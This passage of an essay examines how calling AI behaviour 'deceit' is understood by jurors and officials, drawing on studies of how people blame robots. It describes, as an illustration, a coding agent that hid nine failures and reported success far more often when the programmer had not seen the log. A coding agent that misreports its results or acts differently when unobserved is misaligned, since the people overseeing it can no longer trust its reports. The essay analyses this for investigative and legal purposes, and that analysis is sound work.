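An investigator may use "deceit" only to predict behaviour, but other people will also hear an accusation. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Markus Kneer (2021) tested how 399 people judged humans and robots that said something deceptive. Participants were willing to say that a robot intended to deceive. They were as willing to call a robot's statement a lie as a human's, and they blamed the robot as much as the human.

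People may be speaking loosely when they attribute mental states to a robot, as when someone says that a car "refuses" to start. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, with 513 participants. In their story, a human, a company or a robot knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three and judged them similarly blameworthy. When they could say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they were generally unwilling to do so. But they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't, so they did not react to it exactly as they would have to a person.

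The experiments used short written stories, so they do not show how jurors would weigh disputed evidence about a real system. They do suggest that jurors could misunderstand an expert who testifies that the coding agent "knew" about the nine failures. The expert might mean that copies of the agent gave the right number when asked, but jurors could think that the agent had the failures in mind and decided to hide them. They might also shift to the agent some of the blame that belongs to the managers who released it. Officials and company directors could easily make the same mistakes.

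Avoiding the word "deceit" would not remove the problem, because the alternatives are loaded too. "Hallucination" suggests an innocent cause, and a company can use it before anyone has investigated. Some decision-makers also cannot choose their words, since California's SB 53 requires reports about "deceptive techniques". An investigator can at least describe the behaviour first, for example by writing that the agent reported success in 40 of 100 runs when the programmer had not seen the log, and in 2 of 100 when she had. Readers can then judge whether "deceit" is a fair description.
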